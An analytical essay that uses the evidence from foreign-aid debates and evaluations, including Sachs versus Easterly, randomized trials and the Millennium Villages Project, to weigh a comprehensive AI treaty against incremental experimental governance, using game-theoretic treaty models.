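# Global AI treaties or step-by-step experiments: what the evidence on foreign aid suggests

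## The aid dispute and the choice facing AI governance

Foreign aid is the money, goods and expert help that richer governments, international bodies and charities provide to poorer countries. Since about 2005, economists have argued publicly over how to give it. Some say aid fails when it is small and scattered, so they want large, coordinated programmes. Others say large programmes fail because the people who design them know too little and answer to nobody for the results. A third group thought the debate was too general to settle and began running experiments on particular kinds of aid.

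Governments face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners want a comprehensive treaty, a binding agreement intended for nearly all relevant states. It would cover the whole problem at once, with rules, enforcement and verification, which is how parties check that the others are complying. Others prefer incremental experimental governance, in which governments adopt limited measures one at a time, evaluate them, and then expand, change or drop them.

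### Sachs, Easterly and the experimenters

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, directed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the UN on how to meet its poverty targets for 2015. His book *The End of Poverty* (2005) rests on the idea of a poverty trap. *Ending Africa's Poverty Trap* (Sachs, McArthur and colleagues, 2004) had explained the mechanism a year earlier. People who need their whole income to survive save nothing, so the country builds up no capital. Foreign investors might supply it, but bad roads and a poorly schooled workforce keep them away. A little capital does little good in any case, because a factory needs electricity, a working port and literate workers before it can produce much. Economists call this a threshold effect, meaning that investment yields little until it passes a critical level. Sachs and colleagues therefore wanted donors to offer well-governed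 African countries a "big push", a large investment in many areas at once.

The book turned the theory into a programme, which Easterly (2006) summarised in *The Big Push Déjà Vu*. Rich countries would double aid to about $100 billion a year and nearly double it again by 2015. The money would buy a package covering almost everything the poor lacked, since success in any one area "depends on investments across the board". Donors could eventually stop paying because households that rose above subsistence would save and pay taxes, and growth would sustain itself. Sachs told a New York audience that the world could end extreme poverty within twenty years if rich countries gave the 0.7 per cent of national income they had long promised. According to the transcript, Sachs and Myers (2005), *The End of Poverty*, he wanted donors to pay only for plans they could monitor and audit, and would rather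 hand over bed nets than cash.

William Easterly of New York University, who had spent 16 years as a World Bank economist, replied in *The White Man's Burden* (2006). He divided the aid world into planners, who impose a blueprint from above, and searchers, who find what works by trial and feedback. *Planners vs. Searchers in Foreign Aid* (Easterly, 2006) gave the Bangladeshi lender Grameen Bank as an example of a searcher in aid. Searchers are common wherever customers can take their money elsewhere or voters can remove a politician, but the recipients of most aid can do neither. Easterly's lecture *How Will Greater Foreign Aid Help the Poor This Time?* (2006) described the consequence: the West had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades, and babies with diarrhoea were still going without a ten-cent dose of rehydration salts.

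Easterly blamed the planners' position more than their competence. Administrators at the top cannot see what officials in a distant clinic do, so they cannot reward good work or stop bad work. They also lack basic facts. The Millennium Project's staff had so little energy data for Cambodia that they used figures from Bangladesh to cost their plan. The plan listed 449 interventions, for which all donors and recipients shared responsibility, so no person or agency was accountable for any single result. Easterly instead wanted independent evaluation and agencies that specialise in tasks for which they can be held accountable. He pointed to a vaccination campaign that cut measles cases in seven southern African countries from 60,000 in 1996 to 117 in 2000, though he called this kind of evidence anecdotal.

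The aid dispute rested on a factual disagreement about what keeps countries poor. Sachs and colleagues found that tropical African countries grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than other developing countries between 1980 and 2000, even after allowing for initial income and the quality of government. Easterly looked instead at the 24 countries with the worst ratings for both corruption and democracy in 1984 and found that they had since grown 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. Once he allowed for bad government, a country's initial poverty no longer predicted slow growth. Sachs's result suggests that something besides initial income and government quality slowed Africa's growth, but that need not be a poverty trap. Easterly's result is evidence against a general poverty trap, though he granted that economists still disputed whether corruption causes poverty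 or poverty causes corruption.

Sachs and Easterly were both less extreme than their labels suggested. Sachs objected to having his scheme called top-down planning, and in New York he described how Kenyan villagers overruled his doubts and built their own clinic in five weeks. *Planners & Seekers* (Kurlantzick, 2006) pointed out that most of the Asian successes Easterly admired had combined searching with national planning. An essay from the Center for Global Development attributed the difference between the two men to their fears, with Sachs more concerned about failing to act and Easterly about doing harm by acting.

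Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *More Than 1 Billion People Are Hungry in the World* (2011) that the argument "cannot be solved in the abstract". In 2003 they had helped to found a research centre, now the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, to run randomized trials. A randomized trial assigns an intervention at random, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it. In an essay for Boston Review, Banerjee explained why random assignment matters. Kenyan schools that used flip charts to teach science had better results than schools without them, even after researchers allowed for every other difference they could measure. But keener parents might have explained both the charts and the results. The researchers then gave charts to every second school on an alphabetical list of 178, in effect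 a lottery, and found no benefit.

The method also helps explain why a weak link between aid and growth, which Easterly stressed, is compatible with some aid working very well. By Banerjee's figures, getting one more child into primary school for a year cost $3.25 through deworming medicine and about $6,000 through welfare payments to mothers (which, he noted, help families in other ways). Suppose one country chooses the cheap program and another the expensive one, and both get the same result. Anyone who compares only total spending and results will conclude that aid money makes no difference, even though the cheap program achieved far more per dollar.

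Banerjee and Duflo wanted to test for each kind of poverty trap separately, though they did not deny that such traps exist. In a hunger trap, the poor eat too little to work, and so earn too little to eat. Researchers in two regions of China gave randomly chosen poor households a large subsidy on rice or wheat noodles. The households ate less of the subsidised food and more shrimp and meat, and their calorie intake did not rise. This is evidence against a hunger trap among those households, but not against traps caused by bad roads or low savings. Banerjee and Duflo concluded in their 2011 book, *Poor Economics*, that "no single lever will solve every problem".

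The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019) gave Banerjee, Duflo and Michael Kremer the economics prize for this approach. Its limited scope matters a good deal for treaties. Angus Deaton, replying to Banerjee in Boston Review, observed that only a fraction of aid projects could ever go through such a trial. Banerjee himself had said that nobody can sensibly assign exchange-rate policies to countries at random.

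### Forms of international rule

States that want to act together can choose among several forms of agreement. A binding treaty creates duties under international law, but only for the states that join it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for instance, member states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them and must accept inspections. In a framework convention, governments first agree on a goal, shared research and regular meetings, and leave specific limits to later agreements called protocols. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did, and governments then tightened those limits several times as the science improved.

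A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force. States and companies can both make one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen AI developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. A technical standard is a detailed specification for making, testing or managing something. Experts usually draft standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and firms may ignore them until a law or contract requires compliance.

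A treaty can be legally binding without being ambitious. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was binding, but it prohibited nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, not underground. A framework convention can start as a modest measure and grow into a nearly comprehensive treaty, which makes it a possible compromise between the two camps on AI.

### Two positions on AI

The case for a comprehensive treaty begins with the harm a single developer could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than humans, the AI will kill everyone. If they are right, a country that restrains only its own companies gains little safety and falls behind the countries that carry on.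 They therefore want an enforced worldwide halt.

One can favour international control without being so sure of extinction. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revives a 1946 American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. They admit that such a body would cut deeply into national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but they argue that some new technologies may demand solutions on that scale. As with Sachs, the worry is that partial effort achieves little. In the AI case, however, the shortfall is in participation, and extra money from willing states cannot make up for a capable state that stays out.

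Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can yet put a reliable probability on an AI catastrophe. They also think confining powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would create dangers of its own. They prefer steps that would help under many different forecasts, such as incident reporting and stronger defences against misuse. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises in advance to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a promise. Hatz reviews critics of nuclear-style control, who add that AI develops quickly and unpredictably and is hard to detect, so a detailed regime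 might fit badly from the start.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the world can recover from a mistake. Easterly ended his review of Sachs with the political scientist James C. Scott's advice to "take a small step, stand back, observe". That advice is good only if somebody survives the bad steps and can learn from them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive them with sufficiently capable AI. Advocates of limited measures can answer that a treaty can fail too. Governments might restrict the wrong thing, or spend years on a text that states whose participation is necessary refuse to sign. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for nuclear control because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

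### Three distinctions

In both disputes, people often use "big" and "small" without separating three qualities of a programme. The first is its reach, which can be global or local. The second is whether it is comprehensive or narrow, according to how many parts of a problem it takes on. The third is whether anyone has tested it by estimating what would have happened without it, usually with a comparison group of people or places that did not receive it.

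Smallpox eradication was global but narrow. Banerjee suspects that it and similar campaigns succeeded because their organisers started with a well-defined project that they knew worked, and could measure the results. Gyandoot, a scheme that set up village computer kiosks in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, was local and narrow, but its small size did not lead anybody to learn from it. Banerjee found no rigorous evidence behind the scheme. A World Bank sourcebook acknowledged that power cuts and poor connections had hurt the kiosks and that only a few were commercially viable, but still wrote of the scheme's "success".

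Sachs's ideas do not fit a single category either. The Millennium Villages Project, which tried out his package in selected African villages, was local and comprehensive. His worldwide plan was global and comprehensive, and parts of it had been tested. Researchers had already evaluated bed nets and vaccines with good results, but nobody had tested delivering hundreds of such things together. The Millennium Project's own staff wrote that poor countries offered very few successful examples of large-scale expansion.

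The same distinctions matter for AI. A worldwide ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons would be global but narrow, while one country's AI statute could be comprehensive without being global. A company pledge that nobody evaluates is incremental but, like the kiosks, not experimental.

Aid is a useful comparison because donors also had to choose between large schemes and gradual trials while knowing little about what would work, and researchers have since measured many of the results. But the comparison may mislead. Aid workers can usually compare one village with another and try again after a failure, whereas the world has only one international order for AI, rival states have reasons to evade its rules, and some failures might allow no second attempt.

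## Theory: when partial efforts fail and when large plans fail

Sachs's big push descends from a wartime plan for Eastern Europe, which Paul Rosenstein-Rodan set out in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), part of a report on postwar reconstruction. He estimated that about a quarter of the region's 100 to 110 million people had too little useful work. If a large shoe factory hired 20,000 of them, they would spend only a small part of their wages on shoes, so the factory would have trouble selling what it made. But if a million people started work at the same time in industries that together made most of the things workers buy, they would buy one another's products, and all the factories would have customers.

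Training posed a similar problem, because a firm that teaches peasants to run machines may lose them to a competitor. Firms therefore train too few workers, even though firms as a group would profit from more training. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted one huge trust to plan the region's new industry because it would collect the gains that separate firms create for one another without being paid. He borrowed an example about an underground railway whose fares would not have covered its cost. A company bought the land and houses along the route, built the line, and covered the shortfall from the rise in property values.

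### Two equilibria

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, modeled this story mathematically and found that it works only with an extra assumption. In their model, every industry has small workshops and one firm that could build a factory. The factory ties up some workers before it produces anything, which is a fixed cost, but afterwards each of its workers produces more than a workshop worker does. It cannot charge more than the workshops, so it recovers the fixed cost only if it sells enough.

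In the simplest version there is no trap. A factory helps other firms only when its owners spend their profits on those firms' goods. If the first factory loses money, its owners spend less, the market shrinks, and a second factory would lose even more. A trap appears only when a factory can lose money and still help other firms, which can happen if factories have to pay higher wages to draw people out of the workshops.

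In a simple example, each industry has 100 workers and each unit of goods sells for 1. A workshop worker makes one unit and earns 1. A factory needs 20 workers for set-up, and each of its other workers makes two units, but it has to pay all its workers 1.5 each. If only one firm builds a factory, its customers are still mostly workshop workers, so it sells 100 units. It needs 50 workers to make them and 20 for set-up, so it pays 105 in wages and loses 5. If every firm builds a factory, each employs 100 workers, and the 80 who are not setting up make 160 units. Wages of 150 and profit of 10 are then just enough to buy all 160 units.

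This economy has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Either nobody builds a factory because nobody else is building, or everybody builds and everybody is better off. But both equilibria exist only if setting up a factory takes between about 17 and 25 workers. Below 17, a lone factory makes money and needs no push. Above 25, factories lose money even if they all open together. In general, with L workers per industry, F workers needed for set-up, factory productivity α and a wage premium v, both equilibria exist only if L(1 − (1 + v)/α) < F(1 + v) and α(L − F) > L(1 + v). Someone who wants a big push therefore has to show that the number of set-up workers falls in this range, as well as that investments support one another.

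One objection is that a factory able to export does not need customers at home. Murphy and colleagues answer with figures on fast-growing countries of more than 20 million people, where home demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output. These figures show where firms sold their goods, not whether they could have sold them elsewhere. Direct tests of poverty traps have mostly studied households. *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (Karlan, Raswan and Udry, 2026) found no persuasive sign of a threshold in seven programmes, but a trap that affects a whole economy can easily go undetected in household data.

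Murphy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a railway, which may not pay unless many factories use it, while the factories cannot open without it. If the government subsidizes only the railway, the country might end up with an expensive line and no freight, so the government may also have to coordinate the factory owners. Murphy and colleagues think persuasion might sometimes be enough, because each firm wants to invest once it expects the others to.

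### Why states stay out of treaties

States that restrain themselves for the common good are often in a worse position than those factory owners, because other states can benefit from their restraint without restraining themselves, which economists call free riding. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has spent much of his career studying how far treaties can overcome this problem. No world government exists to make states join a treaty, so he looks for self-enforcing treaties, in which no member would gain by leaving, no outsider would gain by joining, and the members would not want to rewrite the terms.

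In principle, any number of states that deal with one another repeatedly can keep cooperating by agreeing that if anyone defects, everyone will stop for good, provided they care enough about the future. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that governments can always renegotiate. After a defection, the others would usually do better to forgive it and carry on than to punish themselves along with the offender. Potential defectors know this and ignore the threat.

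Barrett also separates staying out of a treaty from joining and then cheating. The most harm a member can do by cheating is what it would do by leaving. A threat strong enough to keep members in is therefore strong enough to stop them from cheating, and the hard part is getting states to join. But Barrett assumes that states can see what other states do. No threat, however credible, would deter a state that could train a forbidden AI system in secret, so this result would apply to an AI treaty only if the treaty had good verification.

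### Ten states, two cases

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI development by giving up 4 units of benefit. In case A, each state that restrains gives all ten states, including itself, 1 unit. In case B, every state gains 10 units if at least eight restrain, and nothing otherwise.

| States restraining | A: each restrainer | A: each other state | A: total | B: each restrainer | B: each other state | B: total |
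| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 | −4 | 0 | −20 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 | −4 | 0 | −28 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 6 | 10 | 68 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 | 6 | – | 60 |

Case A is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. A state that restrains itself loses 4 and gets 1 back, so it is 3 worse off than if it had carried on. But the world as a whole gains 10 from its restraint, so each additional state that joins raises total welfare by 6. If all ten restrain themselves, each ends up with 6.

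A treaty helps because its members decide together. Four members would only break even, since each would put in 4 and receive 4, but five would gain 1 each. None of the five would leave, because the other four would then have no reason to continue and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0. A sixth state would not join either, because its gain would fall from 5 to 2. In Barrett's theory, the treaty therefore stops at five members and delivers 30 of the possible 60. The ten states could try to do better by agreeing that all would stop contributing if anyone pulled out. But if one did, the other nine would get 5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would continue.

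Barrett's most discouraging result is that treaties tend to attract fewer members when cooperation is worth more. Suppose each restrainer gave every state 3 instead of 1. Two states would now gain by restraining together, so the treaty would stop at two members, with a total gain of 52 out of a possible 260. If the benefit were only a half, restraint would take nine members to be worthwhile, and the total gain would be 9 out of a possible 10. The smaller treaty still does more good than the larger one, but it leaves far more undone. States can escape this result by changing the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with outsiders.

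Case B, like the factory economy, has two equilibria. If no other state restrains itself, a state that does so loses 4. If exactly eight restrain themselves, none of them wants to stop, because a state that stopped would gain 4 but lose 10. A state should restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that exactly seven others will, since 40% of 10 is 4. The treaty can remove most of this risk with a clause that requires nothing of anyone until eight states have ratified. Such clauses are common, and Barrett suspects that in most treaties they coordinate members but do little to deter free riders.

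States are still tempted to free ride in case B. The two states outside get 10 each while the eight inside get 6, so every state would like to be one of the two. But if three stay out, everyone gets nothing. Unlike in case A, a state can free ride safely only if enough others have already committed.

A small trial would also give different results in the two cases. In case A, one willing state could restrain itself for a few years, and an evaluator would correctly find that the world gained 10 for a loss of 4. In case B, a trial with seven states would lose 28 and produce no benefit. A careful evaluator would recommend ending it, even though one more state would have made it succeed. This is the best theoretical argument against judging a treaty by a pilot, and it also applies to the lone factory that lost 5.

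Case B assumes, though, that everyone knows eight is enough. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed that a treaty can quite easily keep states on the safe side of a known threshold if the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the cost of avoiding it, because a state that backed out would bring the catastrophe on itself. When nobody knows where the threshold lies, one state's effort changes the odds only slightly, so states again have a reason to free ride.

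Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. If a group together bought enough poker chips, each member avoided losing about €15. When the players knew that 150 chips would be enough, 18 of 20 groups succeeded. In each of the two failures, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few that they were certain to lose the money, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of losing it.

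The incentives explain the collapse. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip reduced the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also paid each player 5 cents. A chip was therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who bought it, and after ten cheap chips, each further one cost that player €1. Students with identical stakes are a poor stand-in for governments, but they could exchange proposals and pledges before they chose, and most of those facing an unknown threshold bought less than they had pledged.

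### Which case AI resembles

Some AI harms, plausibly including fraud and bad medical advice, grow with the number of careless systems in use. A state that makes its developers take more care reduces these harms at home and abroad. This is close to case A. Under the theory, some states will join a treaty and many will free ride, but partial participation is still worth having, which favours incremental experimental governance.

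A single country without safeguards can be enough to allow misuse of a dangerous ability. If models from ten countries could all help someone design a pathogen, and nine countries required effective safeguards, the attacker could use a model from the tenth. Barrett calls such problems "weakest links", because the result depends on whoever contributes least. These problems, and the danger from any single developer that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, correspond to case B with the threshold raised to ten. All ten states must then take part, and a state that shares these payoffs wants to do so as long as all the others do. But a state that doubts the danger, or expects to gain more than 10 from carrying on, can spoil the result for the other nine. Partial restraint still has some value if having fewer developers delays a catastrophe, as it might.

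The ten-state example leaves out rivalry. It fixes the loss from restraint at 4, but in an arms race a state may lose much more by holding back if its rival does not. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, therefore treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each party will cooperate if it trusts the other to. These classifications are plausible, but nobody derived them from evidence about what governments want.

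Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If the states consider catastrophe little worse than losing to the rival, both race. If they consider it bad enough, both pause without needing a treaty. In between, under some conditions, each will pause if it trusts the other to, so a treaty could help. Under others, the leading state prefers to pause but the one behind sees an opportunity and races. Pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

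Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15% is their reading of expert surveys. The general point holds without that figure, but it depends on what governments believe about the danger. Even if the danger is great enough that a treaty would be in every state's interest, the treaty will fail if an important government thinks the danger is small.

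A state in the lead has less reason to join a treaty, but may still do so. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could gain from a treaty under plausible assumptions about the prize and the risk of doom, and the trailing state could offer it concessions. Such results show which combinations of beliefs would support an agreement, but not which combination governments hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how states propose, join and keep an AI agreement, describes its figures for national interests and monitoring costs as illustrative.

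### What planners cannot know

Opponents of large plans argue that even if every state were willing to cooperate, the people drafting the plan might not know enough to write a good one. Hayek (1945) made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, often incomplete or contradictory, and much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place that no statistician could collect. Prices let people act on facts they do not know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never learn whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

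Rosenstein-Rodan had claimed almost the reverse two years earlier, that a planning board would have data no individual businessman could have. Both could be right about different facts. A board that decides which factories to build knows what customers and suppliers each will have, but not which local foreman is competent. Murphy and colleagues similarly allow that governments can manage railways and power stations comparatively well, because such projects are fairly standard and need less local knowledge.

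An AI treaty would involve both kinds of fact. A treaty secretariat could easily track who has promised restraint, which is what states need to know in case B. It would know much less than developers do about how engineers might get round a limit on computing power, and much less than hospitals and banks do about where AI systems fail in use. Some facts are not yet known to anyone, such as the level of ability at which an AI system would escape human control. Neither a market nor a ministry can gather these facts until someone discovers them.

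In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. A piecemeal reformer picks a specific evil, such as poverty among the unemployed, sets up an institution to deal with it, such as an insurance scheme, and watches what happens. Somebody who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Rulers committed to a grand design also tend to suppress the complaints that would have revealed their mistakes. Popper argued that when a small reform fails, the damage is limited and people can put it right, though he did not claim that small reforms usually work.

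Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought officials had little choice but to change policy in small steps. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959), he imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. A fully rational administrator would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy against that ranking. Lindblom thought this feasible only for very simple problems. Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and adjust it later. They also often agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Karnofsky's if-then commitments rely on similar agreement.

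Lindblom admitted that officials who work this way overlook important options and outcomes. This can be a serious problem in Case B, where each of the first seven states to restrain itself makes the total worse. An official who starts from no restraint and compares only neighbouring policies would reject the first step and never discover that restraint by eight states would succeed. But a planner who wrongly believed that six were enough could commit six states to a permanent loss. Big-push theory helps a planner who roughly knows the threshold. If the threshold is unknown, the planner faces Hayek's knowledge problem, and the states face the incentives under which Barrett and Dannenberg's students failed.

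### Errors that nobody can undo

Learning by trial and error requires errors that people can see, survive and reverse. When errors are irreversible, a series of experiments can be dangerous even if each one looks fairly safe. If a government permits ten AI experiments one after another, each with a 10% chance of irreversible loss, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of irreversible loss is therefore about 65%.

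That calculation treats the ten risks as independent. If all ten experiments depend on the same unknown fact, so that either all of them are deadly or none is, the total risk stays at 10%. Even with independent risks, if early warnings allowed the government to stop half of the fatal experiments in time, the risk would fall to 5% per experiment and about 40% overall. So a critic of incremental experimental governance needs to show that the risks accumulate, while a defender needs to show that small failures will come before large ones and that somebody will notice and act on them before it is too late.

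Both adopting a comprehensive treaty and going without one can cause permanent losses, so irreversibility does not automatically favour the treaty. Governments can lift a ban on training large models, but nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it, which is a good reason to prefer delay when the stakes are high. However, a treaty strict enough to stop every state from training such models would need powerful inspectors and penalties, and governments that had grown used to these powers might keep them after the danger had passed. Patients might also die waiting for a treatment that AI could have found.

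### When a lesson carries over from aid to AI

A fair test needs enough comparable units to divide into groups. The Kenyan flip-chart trial had 178 schools. A regulator could require new safeguards for AI advice in half of a country's clinics and compare them with the other half. It could not do the same with the few companies that train the most capable models, let alone with a global treaty. Aid research can at most provide evidence about parts of a treaty, such as whether inspectors report honestly.

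Feedback also has to arrive in time to be useful. A school trial can produce test scores within a year or two. But suppose an AI treaty halved the annual chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely with the treaty and 82% likely without it, so governments would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the treaty worked. They would have to count something more common, such as accidents or near misses, and hope that it rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe.

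In both foreign aid and AI policy, some decisions are easier to reverse than others. Schools can stop using flip charts that don't help, but a badly planned dam may permanently displace a town. A rule requiring AI companies to report incidents is easy to repeal, so it is much more like the flip charts than the dam. The release of a dangerous model is hard to undo, and evidence that trial and error works in schools gives little reason to use it for such releases.

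AI developers and rival states often have a reason to defeat a rule, unlike children who take deworming tablets. A company could split a large training run into smaller ones to stay under a legal limit, or move the work abroad. A rule's first-year results may therefore not last once those it governs learn how to avoid it. The most relevant lessons from aid probably come from programmes that tried to control officials or contractors, who also had reasons to avoid scrutiny.

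If one refusal can undo everyone else's work, the average result among willing participants is a poor guide to whether an effort will succeed. A village that declines a school programme does little damage to the village next door. But the smallpox campaign had to reach every country, because any country where the virus still circulated could have infected the others again. This makes smallpox eradication a closer parallel to controlling very dangerous AI than most aid is. The parallel is limited because a government that refuses to restrain AI may expect to gain a great deal, whereas no government gained anything by having smallpox among its people.

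## Observational studies of large aid programmes

If separate aid efforts fail because each one needs the others, a village that receives them all at once should do far better than one that receives only a few. Few aid programmes have come as close to testing this as the Millennium Villages Project, which Sachs led from Columbia University. The project did not choose its villages at random, so researchers have had to evaluate it with observational methods, comparing places that had the programme with places that did not and trying to adjust for other differences between them.

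### The Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project began in 2005 and had spread to 14 sites in ten African countries by the end of 2006. It aimed to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2015 on poverty, hunger, schooling and health, at first within five years and later within ten. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018) report in *The Millennium Villages Project* that farmers got subsidised fertiliser and seed, and that the project built schools and clinics, paid community health workers, gave out bed nets, and extended roads, water pipes and power lines. Ten sites ran for the full decade, each with a core of about 6,000 people who received the most support.

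The UN Millennium Project estimated that meeting the goals would take $101 to $127 per person per year from all sources. Spending in the core villages of the Millennium Villages Project averaged $132 in the first half of the project and $109 in the second. The project's own share fell from $66 to $25 as donations shrank, and governments, other donors and the villagers paid the rest. These figures leave out the salaries of scientists and support staff who worked elsewhere. Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, put the full cost at $150 per villager per year in 2009 dollars, and noted that the project was roughly as large as the local economy.

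The designers of the Millennium Villages Project did not plan a comparison group. Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*. Earlier studies, often controlled trials, had already shown that the separate measures worked, so the open question was whether anyone could deliver them together on budget. The project also could not afford to work with other villages, especially if it was to offer them the same package later. But a trial showing that bed nets prevent malaria does not measure how much better off a village will be with the whole package than if its government and other charities had carried on as before.

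The results of similar programmes gave good reason to check whether the Millennium Villages worked. In 1979 Kenya began a five-year programme of fertiliser, credit, roads and irrigation for 40,000 households, some of them in the region that later had the first Millennium Village. Five years after the programme ended, the World Bank found no lasting effect on farmers. In the 1990s a Chinese programme covered 1,800 villages, where incomes and savings at first grew faster than in comparable villages. Five years after the funding ended, living standards in the comparison villages had improved just as much.

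In June 2010 the Millennium Villages Project published three-year results from five sites and attributed the changes since the start to its own work. One of the "biggest impacts" it listed for Sauri, in Kenya, was a fourfold rise in the share of households with a mobile phone. But phone ownership had risen about as much in the surrounding countryside. Clemens and Demombynes used national household surveys to estimate the change in the regions around three of the sites, in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, and subtracted it from the change in the villages. This method is called difference-in-differences. If bed-net use rises by 40 percentage points in project villages and by 25 in the region, for instance, the estimated effect is 15 points.

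Subtracting the regional trends substantially reduced the apparent gains on six of seven indicators in Kenya, eight of nine in Ghana and four of nine in Nigeria. In Kenya and Ghana, it often cut them by about half. In Sauri, the share of births with a skilled attendant fell while it rose in the surrounding region. But some gains remained. Stunting, in which children are too short for their age because of long-term malnutrition, fell much faster at the Kenyan and Nigerian sites than around them.

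Clemens and Demombynes did not present these as the project's true effects. The national surveys came from slightly different years, and project staff had picked the villages by judgement, so the villages might have developed differently even without the project. The exercise does show that before-and-after figures are a poor guide to a project's effects when a whole region is improving. Project researchers made a related mistake in The Lancet in 2012, when they compared the fall in child deaths in the villages with a national trend from a different period. They withdrew the comparison after outside economists objected.

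### Ten sites and one

Mitchell and colleagues, a team that included Sachs, tried to make the missing comparison retrospectively. For each of the ten long-running sites, they found at least five similar villages more than 10 kilometres away. They matched the villages to the site on climate, soil and distance to a city and, where early surveys allowed, on wealth, schooling and health before the project. They registered their method before collecting the final data, and in 2015 they surveyed about 300 households in each site and each comparison group.

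Averaged across the sites, 30 of 40 outcomes were significantly better in the project villages than in the comparison villages, and none was significantly worse. In the project villages, 62 of every 1,000 children born died before the age of five, against 85 in the comparison villages. Farming households were twice as likely to use mineral fertiliser (66% against 33%). Households also owned more assets, but the project had no detectable effect on poverty measured by consumption, as 60% of people in each group consumed less than $1.25 worth of goods a day. Of the 31 outcomes with a target, the project villages met ten and missed 16, and the estimates for the other five were too uncertain to show whether the target was met.

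Nobody had surveyed the comparison villages in 2005, so some of the 2015 differences between them and the project villages may have already existed then. The project had also favoured places with local political support, which the team had no data to match on. The largest estimated effects came from Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, the three countries where the team had no early household data and matched on geography alone. Poor matching may explain those estimates, though the project may really have done best there.

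The count of 30 is also less impressive than it sounds, because some of the 40 outcomes overlap. *Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya, 2019) points out that the 40 include four measures of bed nets, four of malaria and four of anaemia. Others, such as fertiliser use, measure what the project handed out rather than whether people's lives improved.

Masset and colleagues had themselves evaluated a later Millennium Village site, in northern Ghana, which ran from 2012 to 2016 with British government money. Their team was independent of the project and chose its comparison group at the start. It paired each of the 35 project villages with one village nearby and one further away, though it ended up with 68 comparison villages rather than 70. It surveyed about 2,200 households before the work began and again every year for four years, losing fewer than 5% of them.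 It could therefore subtract both the differences that existed at the start and the changes that project and comparison villages had in common.

The project improved seven of 29 indicators. Far more women gave birth with a skilled attendant, and far more households had a decent toilet. Primary school attendance and contraceptive use each rose by about 8 percentage points. Child deaths, underweight and consumption poverty did not measurably change. Access to safe water did not measurably change either, although the project had dug or repaired more than 70 boreholes and water points.

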